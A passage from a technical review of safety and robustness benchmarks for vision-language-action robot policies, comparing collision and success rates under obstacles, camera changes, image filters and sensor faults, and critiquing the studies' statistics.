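Even with the positions supplied, 17.2% of episodes contain a collision, so poor perception probably does not fully explain AEGIS's collisions either. English and colleagues also protect only the hand, and they treat every obstacle as a sphere, which can leave too little clearance for some shapes. In one Object task with the obstacle near the target, their method avoids collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS.

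*VLA-Stem* (2026) trains a separate safety policy to steer around still and moving obstacles. It also works from a compact description of the obstacles and leaves noisy observations of them to future work. A developer can learn little from such tests about whether a robot will see the bottle.

Safety filters that rely on a vision-language model can fail when obstacles move. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that such a model is too slow to run at every step, so these filters use it only at the start of an episode. If a cup then slides across the table, the filter keeps steering the arm away from the cup's old position. The study instead uses signals inside the VLA to infer which object the arm is heading for at each step, then tracks everything else as an obstacle. In a version of SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles, this method did 43% better on average than an oracle whose target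 was chosen at the start of the episode.

### Safety suites in VLA-Arena

*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a general benchmark with both still and moving obstacles. It has 170 tasks in 11 suites, each with three levels, according to *LoopVLA* (2026), which uses it to test a new model. The suites cover safety, distractors, extrapolation to new combinations of tasks, and long sequences of actions. In the safety suites, the robot has to avoid obstacles and other hazards, according to the VLA-Arena project page. The separate distractor suites are an advantage because a tester can score ignoring an object and avoiding it as different skills. The tester can also vary the task structure, the wording of the command and the image independently.

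Whether anyone learns about safety from this depends on which numbers developers publish. *LoopVLA* trains and tests only at the easiest level and reports success averaged over all suites. A policy could hit more obstacles than its predecessor and still improve that average by doing better on long tasks. (*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) complains more generally that safety is at best one attribute among many in such benchmarks.)

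The safety tasks in VLA-Arena mostly involve simple, inanimate obstacles on the table, which is *LIBERO-Safety*'s reason for adding hands that hold objects.

### Eight models on LIBERO-Safety

The π0.5 model that hit so many obstacles in SafeLIBERO was trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. *LIBERO-Safety* first fine-tuned every model on its own varied, collision-free demonstrations. The table shows safe success rates in percent for five of the eight models, including the strongest and the weakest. Each rate is based on 150 episodes.

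| Suite and level | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 0: usual poses | 78.7 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 6.0 |
| Grasping 1: object shifted | 59.3 | 51.3 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| Grasping 2: unfamiliar orientation | 35.3 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| Person 0: standard arrangement | 84.7 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| Person 1: person and objects shifted | 88.7 | 85.3 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 22.0 |
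| Person 2: instruction reworded | 83.3 | 73.3 | 68.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| Table 0: still obstacles | 58.0 | 55.3 | 65.3 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Table 1: moving obstacles | 62.7 | 48.7 | 41.3 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Table 2: unfamiliar shapes | 56.7 | 52.7 | 40.0 | 0.7 | 12.7 |
| Hand 0: still hand | 55.3 | 50.7 | 61.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Hand 1: moving hand | 58.7 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Hand 2: unfamiliar hand and object | 51.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

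π0.5 averages 64% over the twelve rows, and OpenVLA averages 8%. Of the three models left out of the table, VLA-JEPA and GR00T N1.5 each average 53%, and UniVLA averages 30%.

Success rates fall most when the object to be grasped lies in an unfamiliar orientation. π0.5 drops from 78.7% to 59.3% when objects are shifted and to 35.3% when their orientation is unfamiliar, while OpenVLA-OFT drops from 79.3% for shifted objects to 1.3%. A mug on its side needs a different grasp, which a policy can't produce by moving a familiar one a few centimetres. Unfamiliar obstacle shapes barely affect π0.5, which scores 56.7% with them and 58.0% with familiar ones. A policy may only need to know roughly how much space an obstacle takes up to get past it. *LIBERO-Safety* describes a near-total collapse at level 2 for several models, but in this table the clear collapse is in grasping. The models that almost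 never succeeded with unfamiliar obstacles also had few successes with familiar ones.

Several harder levels have higher scores than easier ones. π0.5 does better with moving obstacles on the table than with still ones (62.7% and 58.0%), and better with moving hands than with still ones (58.7% and 55.3%). These results don't show that motion helps, because each level has its own five tasks, and those with moving obstacles may be easier in other ways. A single task that the model always fails would lower a level's average by up to 20 points. Chance could also easily produce the 4.7-point difference for obstacles on the table in 150 episodes. To isolate the effect of motion, a tester would have to run the same task with the obstacle moving and with it standing still.

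*LIBERO-Safety* attributes π0.5's lead over π0 to pretraining on internet data and to planning in subtasks. This may be right, but π0.5 also processed eight times as many examples during fine-tuning. Both models trained for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step for π0 and 256 for π0.5. The extra fine-tuning could explain some of the gap between their averages of 15% and 64%.

In the fifth suite, which tests refusals instead of movements, RoboBrain2.0 refuses 80% of openly harmful commands, 40% of those that break physical common sense and 20% of those where the danger is hidden in the context. RynnBrain-CoP refuses 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so these rates mean little without the refusal rate for harmless requests.

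### Testing the effect of layout

The most direct evidence on layout comes from a separate experiment with π0.5 and stationary obstacles on the table, which changes one aspect of the scene at a time. Success and collisions are in percent. The source gives time in seconds, but the values look more like simulation steps.

| Change | Success | Collisions | Smoothness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 2.7 | −17.64 | 361.7 |
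| Scene appearance | 60.0 | 2.0 | −17.72 | 357.6 |
| Image noise | 58.0 | 3.3 | −17.82 | 365.9 |
| Unseen objects | 56.7 | 3.3 | −17.67 | 366.0 |
| Viewpoint | 60.7 | 4.7 | −17.72 | 362.6 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60.3 | 4.7 | −17.45 | 342.8 |
| Layout | 56.3 | 6.3 | −17.78 | 369.2 |

The success rate stays between 56.3% and 60.7%, but the collision rate more than doubles when the layout changes. *LIBERO-Safety* concludes that the model handles local changes but becomes less safe when objects are rearranged, and calls this a "fundamental bottleneck" in spatial comprehension.

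The collision rates are small, though, so the number of episodes matters. The paper doesn't give that number for this table. Its general protocol implies 150 episodes per row, but three of the rates don't fit. In 150 episodes, a collision rate of 6.3% would mean 9.5 collisions, and success rates of 56.3% and 60.3% would mean 84.5 and 90.5 successes. All three rates fit 300 episodes, where 6.3% is 19 collisions and the baseline of 2.7% is 8.

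It is easy enough to test both possibilities. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with $n$ episodes each and an average of $\bar p$,

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}.$$

Here the difference is 3.67 percentage points and the average is 4.5%.

| Episodes per row | z | Chance of a difference this large without any real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 300 | 2.2 | 3% |

With 150 episodes, the rise could easily be due to chance. With 300, it passes the usual 5% threshold, but the layout change produced the largest of six differences from the baseline. Even if none of the six changes had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this large would be about one in six. A standard correction for six comparisons requires a z of about 2.6, which the rise doesn't reach with either number of episodes.

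The formula also treats the episodes as independent. They come from only five tasks and reuse the same stored starting states across the three seeds, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Changing the layout plausibly does increase collisions, since there is a good geometric reason to expect more of them when objects move, and the experiment points in that direction. But the statistical support is weak, and "bottleneck" is too strong a word for eleven extra collisions in 300 episodes. The evidence that collisions rise with changes in viewpoint or starting pose is weaker still, and the differences in success are indistinguishable from no change.

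### How much depends on the training data

The stable success rates are also less surprising than they look, because the training demonstrations in *LIBERO-Safety* already vary layouts, starting poses, camera positions, textures and lighting. *LIBERO-Safety* describes the rates as zero-shot generalisation, but that term normally means coping with something absent from the training data, and of the six changes, only the unseen objects and perhaps the image noise were new to the model. The table therefore mostly shows that π0.5 can handle the kinds of variation it was trained on. It doesn't show how a π0.5 fine-tuned on plain LIBERO would cope.

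Another comparison comes closer to that case. When π0.5 was fine-tuned on demonstrations without obstacles and then tested under the safety protocol, it succeeded in 18.7% of episodes and collided in 60.3%. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 10.7% and collided in 64.0%. Without any fine-tuning for these tasks, both models succeeded in under 1% of episodes and had collision rates of 75.7% and 80.3%. The table doesn't name the suites behind these averages, so a comparison with the 2.7% above is rough, but the gap is wide enough that the training data very likely account for much of it. The result also agrees with SafeLIBERO, where π0.5 hit obstacles in 83% of episodes after training on ordinary demonstrations. A collision rate for π0.5 therefore means little unless the reader knows what the model was fine-tuned on.

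To test whether the varied demonstrations had taught π0.5 to respond to obstacles or only to repeat a larger collection of detours, the researchers removed the obstacles from the table. A policy that replays detours would still have gone around the empty space, but π0.5 moved straight to the target. The test is informative because the training data contained no scenes without obstacles. The published evidence is an illustration without a count of episodes, so it shows that the model can respond to an obstacle's absence but not how reliably it does so.

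More demonstrations of the same kind seem to help a little. In the suite where a hand holds an unfamiliar object, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of episodes after training on 50 demonstrations per task and in 10.0% after training on 500. Its success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%. With 150 episodes per condition, the drop in collisions has a z-score of 0.7. OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell further, from 20.0% to 11.7%, which gives a z-score of 2.0 with 150 episodes per condition and 2.8 with 300. Since both models moved in the same direction, the benefit is probably real, but it is small for ten times the data. At this rate, more demonstrations alone won't bring collisions near zero.

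The same tasks are largely solvable. CuRobo, the motion planner that generated the demonstrations, succeeded in 87.0% of episodes without a single collision, though it had the large advantage of being given every obstacle's exact position. π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and had collisions in 10.0%. In the remaining 38.7%, about four in five of its failures, it neither reached the goal nor hit anything. Grasping the wrong object is one such failure.

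## Moved cameras and sensor noise

A robot can also hit a plate that nobody has moved if its information about the plate is wrong. Some tests therefore keep the table, objects and task the same while the tester turns the camera, blurs the image or adds errors to the robot's readings of its own position. The arm then takes a different path only because the policy or controller responds to these faults.

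### Turning a camera and moving it

LIBERO-Safety's task files contain two camera changes, turning a camera in place and moving it around the workspace. These changes cause different amounts of error in a policy.

Suppose that the camera is 1 m from a plate, and that the policy has learned which spot in the image belongs to which spot on the table. The camera then turns sideways by an angle $\theta$, and the policy keeps using the old rule. It misplaces the plate by

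$$d\tan\theta = 1\ \mathrm{m}\times\tan 3^\circ \approx 5.2\ \mathrm{cm}.$$

An arm that used to pass the plate with 4 cm to spare could now run into it. If the camera turns the other way, the gap grows to about 9 cm. Tilting has a larger effect when the camera looks down at a slant. At 45°, a 3° tilt shifts the apparent position along the table by 7 to 8 cm. Rolling the camera about its line of sight causes a much smaller shift, about 1 cm for an object 20 cm from the middle of the view.

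When the camera moves around the workspace but stays aimed at its centre, the table seems to rotate about that centre. If the camera moves through an angle $\theta$, an object at distance $r$ from the centre shifts by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. For an object 20 cm from the centre, a 3° move produces a shift of only 1 cm, and the camera has to travel 15° around the table to produce the same 5.2 cm error as a 3° turn in place. But moving the camera also changes which objects hide each other and which of their sides are visible.

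A policy may well correct for these errors. The main image usually shows both the gripper and the object, so a policy can steer by the gap between them instead of by their absolute positions. Turning the camera shifts both by nearly the same amount and hardly changes the gap, but moving the camera changes the gap's direction in the image. The wrist camera can also help, because neither change affects it.

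### Success with a moved camera

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues change the main camera in three ways. They move it up to twice as far away, move it 15–75° around the scene, or turn it in place by 2–10°. The table shows the success rates of all ten models, in percent, under these camera changes and with degraded images.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera changed | Image degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
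| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 74.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 55.6 | 78.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 73.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 79.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 49.9 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 12.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 21.2 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.1 | 10.9 |

The wrist camera makes a large difference. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 56.4% of episodes with it and 10.4% without it. The three models that Fei and colleagues describe as relying on the main camera alone (OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA) almost never succeed. But a wrist camera isn't enough, since π0 has one and scores only 13.8%.

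In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) test turning the camera and moving it separately, along with nine other changes to the robot's hardware and set-up. Each of the eleven changes has five levels, and there are 210 combinations of suite, change and level. They ran 500 episodes per combination for nine models, starting from LIBERO's stored initial states. One model can do only the Long suite, so the pooled results cover the other eight. Those eight succeed in 93.2% of ordinary episodes, 76.7% of episodes at the middle level of change and 50.9% at the highest.

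The middle figure has a 95% interval of 74.2–78.9%. This is wide for 168,000 episodes because results within one task tend to rise and fall together, and each suite has only ten tasks.

The next table shows what the middle level means for each change.

| Change | Size at the middle level | Success, % | Visible in the images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved around the workspace | 20°, and 1.2 times nearer or farther | 44.8 | yes |
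| Main camera turned in place | 10° | 59.6 | yes |
| Robot's base moved | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2 | yes |
| Arm's movements rotated by a calibration error | 10° | 75.2 | no |
| Lens with another field of view | 8° wider or narrower | 77.7 | yes |
| Control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 78.6 | no |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | 84.6 | yes |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6 | only close up |
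| Wrist camera's bracket shifted | 4° and 1 cm | 89.0 | yes |
| Movements too large or too small | 20% | 90.8 | no |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 1 cm and 2° | 93.1 | no |

Cui and colleagues call camera placement the most damaging change. That ranking depends on how they set the levels, because the middle level moves the camera by 20° but turns it by only 10°. Their detailed results allow a fairer comparison at equal angles, although a moved camera also ends up 5% or 10% nearer or farther away. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites.

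| Model | Unchanged | Turned 5° | Moved 5° | Turned 10° | Moved 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 94.1 | 96.2 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 76.0 | 85.1 |
| π0 | 91.9 | 89.3 | 87.9 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 52.9 | 74.9 | 20.1 | 51.5 |

At the same angle, turning is about as harmful as moving for π0.5 and π0, and much more harmful for X-VLA. The geometry offers a plausible explanation. X-VLA outputs absolute positions for the hand, so it has to work out where things are relative to the robot, and turning the camera distorts that most. The other four output shifts of the hand and could rely more on the gap between gripper and object. (X-VLA's training differs in other ways too, so this remains a guess.)

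A 5° camera turn would shift the apparent position of an object 1 m away by 8.7 cm, yet π0.5's performance barely drops. It must be correcting for the change, at least well enough to grasp the target. The 5.2 cm in the worked example is therefore a risk for policies that don't correct, and doesn't measure how far a modern policy's hand strays.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results for π0. In LIBERO-Plus, it scores 13.8% with a changed camera, far below OpenVLA-OFT's 56.4%. In LIBERO-RIG, the two models perform about equally, and when the camera moves by 50°, π0 succeeds in 36% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 28%. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera farther, but that alone wouldn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT does so much better than π0 there. Some unknown difference in how the two groups ran the models probably contributes, so one benchmark's camera score is a weak basis for choosing between these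 models.

A moved camera can also make a task unfair by leaving the target out of the picture. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations under the changed cameras and found that in 5% of the camera episodes, at least one object required by the goal was almost never visible. This doesn't explain the large drops, since OpenVLA-OFT falls to 23% in the Goal suite at the second-highest level of camera movement, where every goal object stays visible. The check covered only goal objects, so a test of collision avoidance would also have to check whether the camera still shows the obstacles.

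### Training on moved cameras

Training a policy on changed views helps a great deal. Fei and colleagues' extra training data contain more than 20,000 runs, including replays of LIBERO's movements with new cameras, filters, lighting and added objects. Fine-tuning on the whole set raised OpenVLA-OFT's score from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras and from 78.6% to 89.3% with degraded images.

Replaying old movements is a weak way to teach a robot about new obstacles, but it is quite sound for moved cameras. If only the camera has moved, the person's recorded movement is still the right one, and the training data pair it with a new picture. However, the camera angles in the test differed from those in the training data by only 5°. Scores for new starting poses of the arm, which the extra data didn't include, rose by less than nine points to 30.3%.

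LIBERO-RIG is a more independent check because Cui and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model, which they call OFT-Plus, on their own camera changes. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over all five levels.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Main camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Field of view | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Wrist camera's bracket shifted | 73.0 | 72.3 |
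| Movements rotated by a calibration error | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Control rate | 66.1 | 65.3 |

The gain persists for the main camera, but it is 17 to 20 points instead of 37. It doesn't extend to the wrist camera, whose position was not varied in training, or to any fault that leaves the images unchanged. The last result is unsurprising, since a policy doesn't learn from altered images how to handle an arm that moves in the wrong direction. But it matters to a buyer, because OFT-Plus would appear robust on a benchmark that varied only cameras, although a calibration error of 25° reduces its success to 13%, slightly below the ordinary model's 15%.

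In a pilot, Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with random cameras. Success under camera changes reached at least 95% of the model's usual level in two of the shorter suites. But success in the Long suite with unchanged hardware fell to 69%. A second mixture of training data raised it to 85% but lost most of the gains under camera changes.

A policy can become robust to a moved camera by not using that camera. NORA's results are identical at every level of the wrist-camera fault because it never receives the wrist image. A policy could similarly learn to rely more on its wrist camera and less on the main one, which would improve its camera score. It would then depend on the camera with the narrowest view of the table to see obstacles. Neither group tested whether OFT-Plus does this. They could test it by adding an obstacle that only the main camera can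 see.

### Five filters and what they leave out

Fei and colleagues degrade images with five filters, each at five strengths:

- **Motion blur** smears the picture along a line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure.
- **Gaussian blur** softens it evenly, as if it were out of focus.
- **Zoom blur** averages several copies of the picture at increasing magnification, up to 1.56 times at the strongest setting.
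- **Fog** adds a bright haze that lowers contrast and colour.
- **Glass blur** pushes pixels a short way to one side or another, like textured glass.

In an image 256 pixels high with LIBERO's 45° field of view, a pixel covers about 3.2 mm at a distance of 1 m. The strongest Gaussian blur, with a width of 10 pixels, therefore spreads an edge over several centimetres. This makes the plate's position harder to read but doesn't move its centre, because the blur spreads equally in both directions. Turning the camera by 3° keeps the plate sharp but shifts it by about 16 pixels, or 5 cm at that distance, so its position is easy to read but wrong.

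The LIBERO-Plus scores combine all five filters. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports each kind of damage separately. It has 22 changes: ten to the images, four to the instruction, three to the robot's readings of itself, three to the commands and two to the scene. The team tested seven models on 40 tasks, with five episodes per task at each of three strengths of every change. Including the unchanged episodes, the total was 93,800. The table gives success rates in percent at the mild, medium and strong settings.

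| Model | Unchanged | Motion blur | Out of focus | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 65.0 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 72.5 / 27.0 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 68.0 / 59.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 56.0 / 26.5 / 2.0 | 68.0 / 37.0 / 1.5 | 70.0 / 62.0 / 63.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 63.0 / 63.5 / 53.0 | 67.0 / 64.0 / 47.0 | 61.5 / 67.0 / 65.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 | 69.0 / 69.5 / 55.5 | 64.5 / 67.5 / 65.0 |
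| UniVLA | 79.0 | 4.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 52.5 / 2.0 / 1.0 | 50.5 / 24.0 / 5.0 |

Strong blur makes π0.5 fail completely but barely affects TBD-VLA, although the two have similar scores on clean images. Covering part of the image lowers success the most overall. Patches over 10%, 20% or 40% of the image cut the seven models' success to a third of its usual level on average.

But the drop from the first column to the others is suspicious. A JPEG image at quality 90, the mild setting, looks almost the same as the original, yet GR00T-N1.7 scores 33.5 points lower with it. π0.5 scores 76% or lower under all 22 changes at their mildest settings. It scores 93% with five stray objects added to the scene but 75.5% with only one, which makes no sense if the objects are what lowers the score.

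Something other than the named changes, possibly the time limit, seems to lower most of these scores. Chen and colleagues stop episodes after 220 steps, which is short for the Long suite, where other researchers allow 500 or more. A policy that failed all ten Long tasks could score at most 75%, close to where π0.5's mild results cluster. But the limit should also apply to the unchanged episodes, where π0.5 reaches 97%. The paper's main result, a fall from 79–97% to 40–63%, therefore probably overstates the damage from the named changes. Checking this still requires running the altered set-up with every change set to zero. The trend from mild to strong is more trustworthy, because whatever causes the common drop presumably affects all three settings.

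(LIBERO-RIG includes a control of this kind. NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, so shifting it should change nothing, and the results differed from the unchanged ones in only 30 of 2,000 episodes.)

### Whether the filters resemble real faults

Fei and colleagues present their filters as simulations of real sensor imperfections. But a filter alters a finished image, and much of a real fault's effect depends on the scene in front of the camera.

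Motion blur is the clearest example of the problem. A fixed camera above a still table blurs only what moves, which is mainly the arm. The motion-blur filter smears everything equally, including the table and the plate. A wrist camera blurs the whole view, but only while the hand is moving, and it blurs near objects more than distant ones. Its image sharpens again when the arm slows down for a grasp. A policy might therefore cope with real motion blur but fail under the filter.

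Focus also depends on distance, so a badly focused lens can show the gripper sharply while blurring the bottle behind it, whereas the filter blurs both. Zoom blur occurs only when a lens zooms during the exposure, and robot cameras often have lenses that can't zoom. Fog is rare in kitchens, although steam or grease on the lens can have a similar effect. None of the five filters reproduces common faults such as a frozen frame, an exposure that keeps adjusting, or grain in poor light.

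How long a fault lasts also matters. A policy could average out a distortion that changes at random from one image to the next, but not a smear that stays in the same place on the lens. Most VLAs couldn't do that averaging because, as *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out, they use a single image or less than a second of video. The paper's own model reads up to a minute of video, so it could in principle use earlier images to recognise an object that a smudge is hiding now, which a policy with only the current image couldn't do.

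Camera changes are more realistic than filters in this respect because the simulator renders the whole scene again from the new position, so objects hide each other as they would in front of a real camera. The evidence that a policy fails with a turned camera is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fails with a foggy one. Both LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR run entirely in simulation. A small test of the filters would be to record a real task with a dirty or badly focused lens and compare a policy's outputs on the real and filtered images.

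### Faults that leave the picture unchanged

A robot can have errors in its readings of its own position, in the calibration between camera and arm, or in the size and timing of its movements, even when every image is perfect. These errors don't show in the images until the arm moves, and even then the policy has to detect that the hand isn't going where it should.

Take a calibration error that rotates every movement by an angle $\varphi$. If the policy asks for a straight movement of 30 cm and doesn't look again, an error of 10° puts the hand 5.2 cm from its goal. A policy that looks again after every small step and re-aims at the target does reach it, but along a curve. The hand always heads off to the same side of the target, which produces a logarithmic spiral. Its greatest distance from the straight line is

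$$r_0\,\sin\varphi\; e^{-\varphi/\tan\varphi},$$

where $r_0$ is the starting distance and $\varphi$ is in radians. For 30 cm, this comes to 1.9 cm at 10° and 5.0 cm at 25°. So a policy can have perfect vision, correct every error and complete the task, and still swing its hand several centimetres into space that it meant to avoid.

X-VLA comes close to such a policy. It outputs positions for the hand to reach, and the software recalculates the remaining gap at every step. With rotated movements, it succeeds in an average of 96.8% of episodes across all levels, compared with 97.6% normally. Cui and colleagues describe the model as largely insensitive to calibration faults, which is true of its task success. But its hand may still take a curved path past the other objects. Nobody measured the curve, though it is probably smaller than in the calculation, because X-VLA outputs a series of nearby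 positions instead of one distant goal.

Cui and colleagues also added noise to the hand position and orientation reported to the policy, while the controller that moves the arm kept the true values. Most models hardly reacted, even to noise of 5 cm. NORA and MolmoAct don't use these readings, but X-VLA does, and its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7%.

They then also gave the controller the same noise, running 100 episodes per level with OpenVLA-OFT in the Spatial suite. The results are in percent.

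| Noise in position | Only the policy receives it | The controller receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 5 mm | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| 1 cm | 97.2 | 89.0 |
| 2 cm | 96.0 | 47.0 |

A faulty joint sensor would normally mislead both, so the main LIBERO-RIG result understates the effect of such a fault, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. The result does show that OpenVLA-OFT relies mostly on camera images to locate the robot's hand.

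LIBERO-MOR suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues added noise of 1, 3 and 5 cm to the reported hand position and 5°, 10° and 15° to its orientation. As the noise increased, GR00T-N1.7's success fell from 59.5% to 33.5% and then 16.5%. With increasingly compressed images, the same model scored 61.5%, 67.0% and 65.0%. Each figure rests on 200 episodes, so that variation could easily be chance. Errors in the reported hand position and orientation therefore seem to hurt GR00T-N1.7 far more than image compression does. This contrast doesn't extend to all visual problems, because strong blur and especially a partly covered image also lower the model's score.

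GR00T-N1.7 wasn't part of LIBERO-RIG, but both groups tested the same trained version of OpenVLA-OFT and got very different results. In LIBERO-RIG, it succeeds in 94.7% of episodes with noise of 5 cm and 8°. In LIBERO-MOR, it succeeds in only 52.0% with noise of 1 cm and 5°, and in 11.5% with 5 cm and 15°. The larger angles are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because noise of 2 cm and 4° doesn't lower the model's success rate in LIBERO-RIG, and the mild LIBERO-MOR setting has less position noise than that and only slightly more angle noise. The LIBERO-MOR figures look more like the second column of the table above. Perhaps the noise reaches the controller in LIBERO-MOR too, or the software that connects the model to the benchmark handles the readings differently.

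The two groups also differ on missing readings. OpenVLA-OFT scored 6.5% when Chen and colleagues replaced all its readings with zeros. Cui and colleagues gave it random or frozen readings and found its success in Spatial unchanged at 97.0%. Here both results could be right, because all zeros may describe a pose that never occurs in the training data and disrupt the network more than a wrong but ordinary pose does. A robot's designer could avoid that failure by sending the last valid reading instead, though a policy that uses its readings would then act on old ones.

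### Slow control and late movements

Policies learn to issue commands at a particular rate, which is 20 a second in LIBERO. Cui and colleagues tested rates of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 a second. At 5 a second, the eight models' success rate fell to 15.3%.

The cause is that the models learn from the demonstrations to command much larger movements than they need. They learn this because, at the usual rate of twenty commands a second, the arm covers only about 17% of the commanded distance before the next command replaces it. At five commands a second, the arm has time to cover 64%. When Cui and colleagues replayed one series of eight movements at both rates, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at the usual rate and 17.4 cm at the slower one.

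OpenVLA-OFT carries out all eight movements before it uses a new image, which takes 0.4 seconds at the usual rate and 1.6 seconds at the slow one. To find out which part of the change did the harm, Cui and colleagues first gave the model four times as long to finish the task, which brought success to only 21% of its normal level. When they instead had it use a new image every 0.4 seconds, success recovered to 80%. For π0.5, which uses new images more often, extra time helped nearly as much as more frequent images. An arm that travels 17 cm between images can reach a plate well outside its planned path, so this is one fault that should reduce both success and safety.

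Late commands lower success rates even more. In a pilot, a delay of 0.4 seconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left delays out of the benchmark because an engineer can fix the problem without changing the model, by letting the arm come to rest before the policy receives its next camera image. This works in LIBERO because nothing on the table moves by itself.

Having the arm stand still while the model decides works less well around people. SimpleMemVLA needs 0.68 seconds for a decision, which Yin and colleagues describe as close to the time a single-image VLA takes. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels 34 cm in that time. Standing still may be the safest thing the arm can do while it waits, but it will then act on an image that shows the hand in its old position. Chen and colleagues kept delays in their benchmark, and all seven models got steadily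 worse as the delay grew from one step to five. Keeping the delays seems the better choice for a safety test.

### What collision counts would add

LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR measure only task success. A policy that freezes when the picture blurs gets the same zero as one that drives the gripper into the table. A policy that keeps its success rate may also be passing much closer to objects than before.

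A simple model shows how much success rates could miss. Suppose that the hand passes a plate at an average distance of 3 cm, and that this distance is normally distributed across episodes with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The hand then touches the plate in about 0.1% of episodes. If a calibration error of 10° shifts the path 2 cm towards the plate, about as much as in the 30 cm movement above, the hand touches the plate in 16% of episodes, over a hundred times as often. If the policy keeps re-aiming at the target, it still completes the task, and none of the three benchmarks would register any change.

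The wrist camera also helps a policy correct its path to the target, because it points at the target and gives better information as the hand approaches. It gives no such help with a bottle beside the forearm halfway there. Small faults could therefore raise collisions well before they lower success, and a setting that looks harmless in LIBERO-RIG might not be. At the lowest of LIBERO-RIG's five levels, pooled success is 91.4%, within the 5% loss that Cui and colleagues chose as their limit for a harmless change.

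Existing collision data suggest such an effect but don't establish it. With π0.5, *LIBERO-Safety* found slightly more collisions under changed viewpoints and image noise, but too few to rule out chance. *ForesightSafety-VLA* reports that the cost of safety violations rises when vision is degraded.

A direct test would need little new software. Cui and colleagues set the fault for every episode in advance, so each faulty episode has a matching fault-free one that starts from the same stored state. A tester could place a plate at a known distance from the arm's usual path, on each side in turn, and record the smallest gap to the plate with and without the fault. Both sides matter because a turned camera or a rotated movement pushes the hand in one direction, and the fault would look like an improvement if the plate were only on the other side. The smallest gap is also more informative than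 a count of contacts. If a 5° turn brings π0.5's hand from 3 cm to 1 cm away from the plate in every episode, the count stays at zero even though there is hardly any room left for a second fault.

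## How risk is scored and how many episodes a claim needs

An arm that clears a plate by a centimetre in every episode has a collision rate of zero, and so does a robot that never moves. Counting safe successes instead gives the motionless robot a score of 0%, but that score can fall either because a robot causes more harm or because it fails more often without causing harm.

### Four outcomes

To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record for every episode whether the robot reached the goal and whether it broke a constraint.

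| | No constraint broken | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | safe success | unsafe success |
| Goal not reached | safe failure | unsafe failure |

The four shares add up to 100%, so three rates are enough to work them all out. If a paper gives the native success rate, the safe success rate and the share of episodes with a violation, then

$$\text{unsafe success} = \text{native success} - \text{safe success},$$
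$$\text{unsafe failure} = \text{violations} - \text{unsafe success},$$

and the rest are safe failures.

A success rate or a violation rate can be misleading on its own. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated hand has to reach a goal among pillars, and a collision doesn't end the episode. Success stays near 100% even when a policy collides in 80% of episodes, because the hand can reach its goal through a pillar. Luo and colleagues point out that a low violation rate can also mean the policy fails before it gets to the dangerous part.

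Even ranking by unsafe success rate can put the wrong policy first. When Fan and colleagues re-scored LIBERO's Object suite, OpenVLA had no unsafe successes in 200 episodes, the best result of 18 policies. But it also had the largest share of unsafe episodes, 14.5%. It failed the task in all of these episodes, and in most of them the arm touched itself.

### Warnings, cost and time at risk

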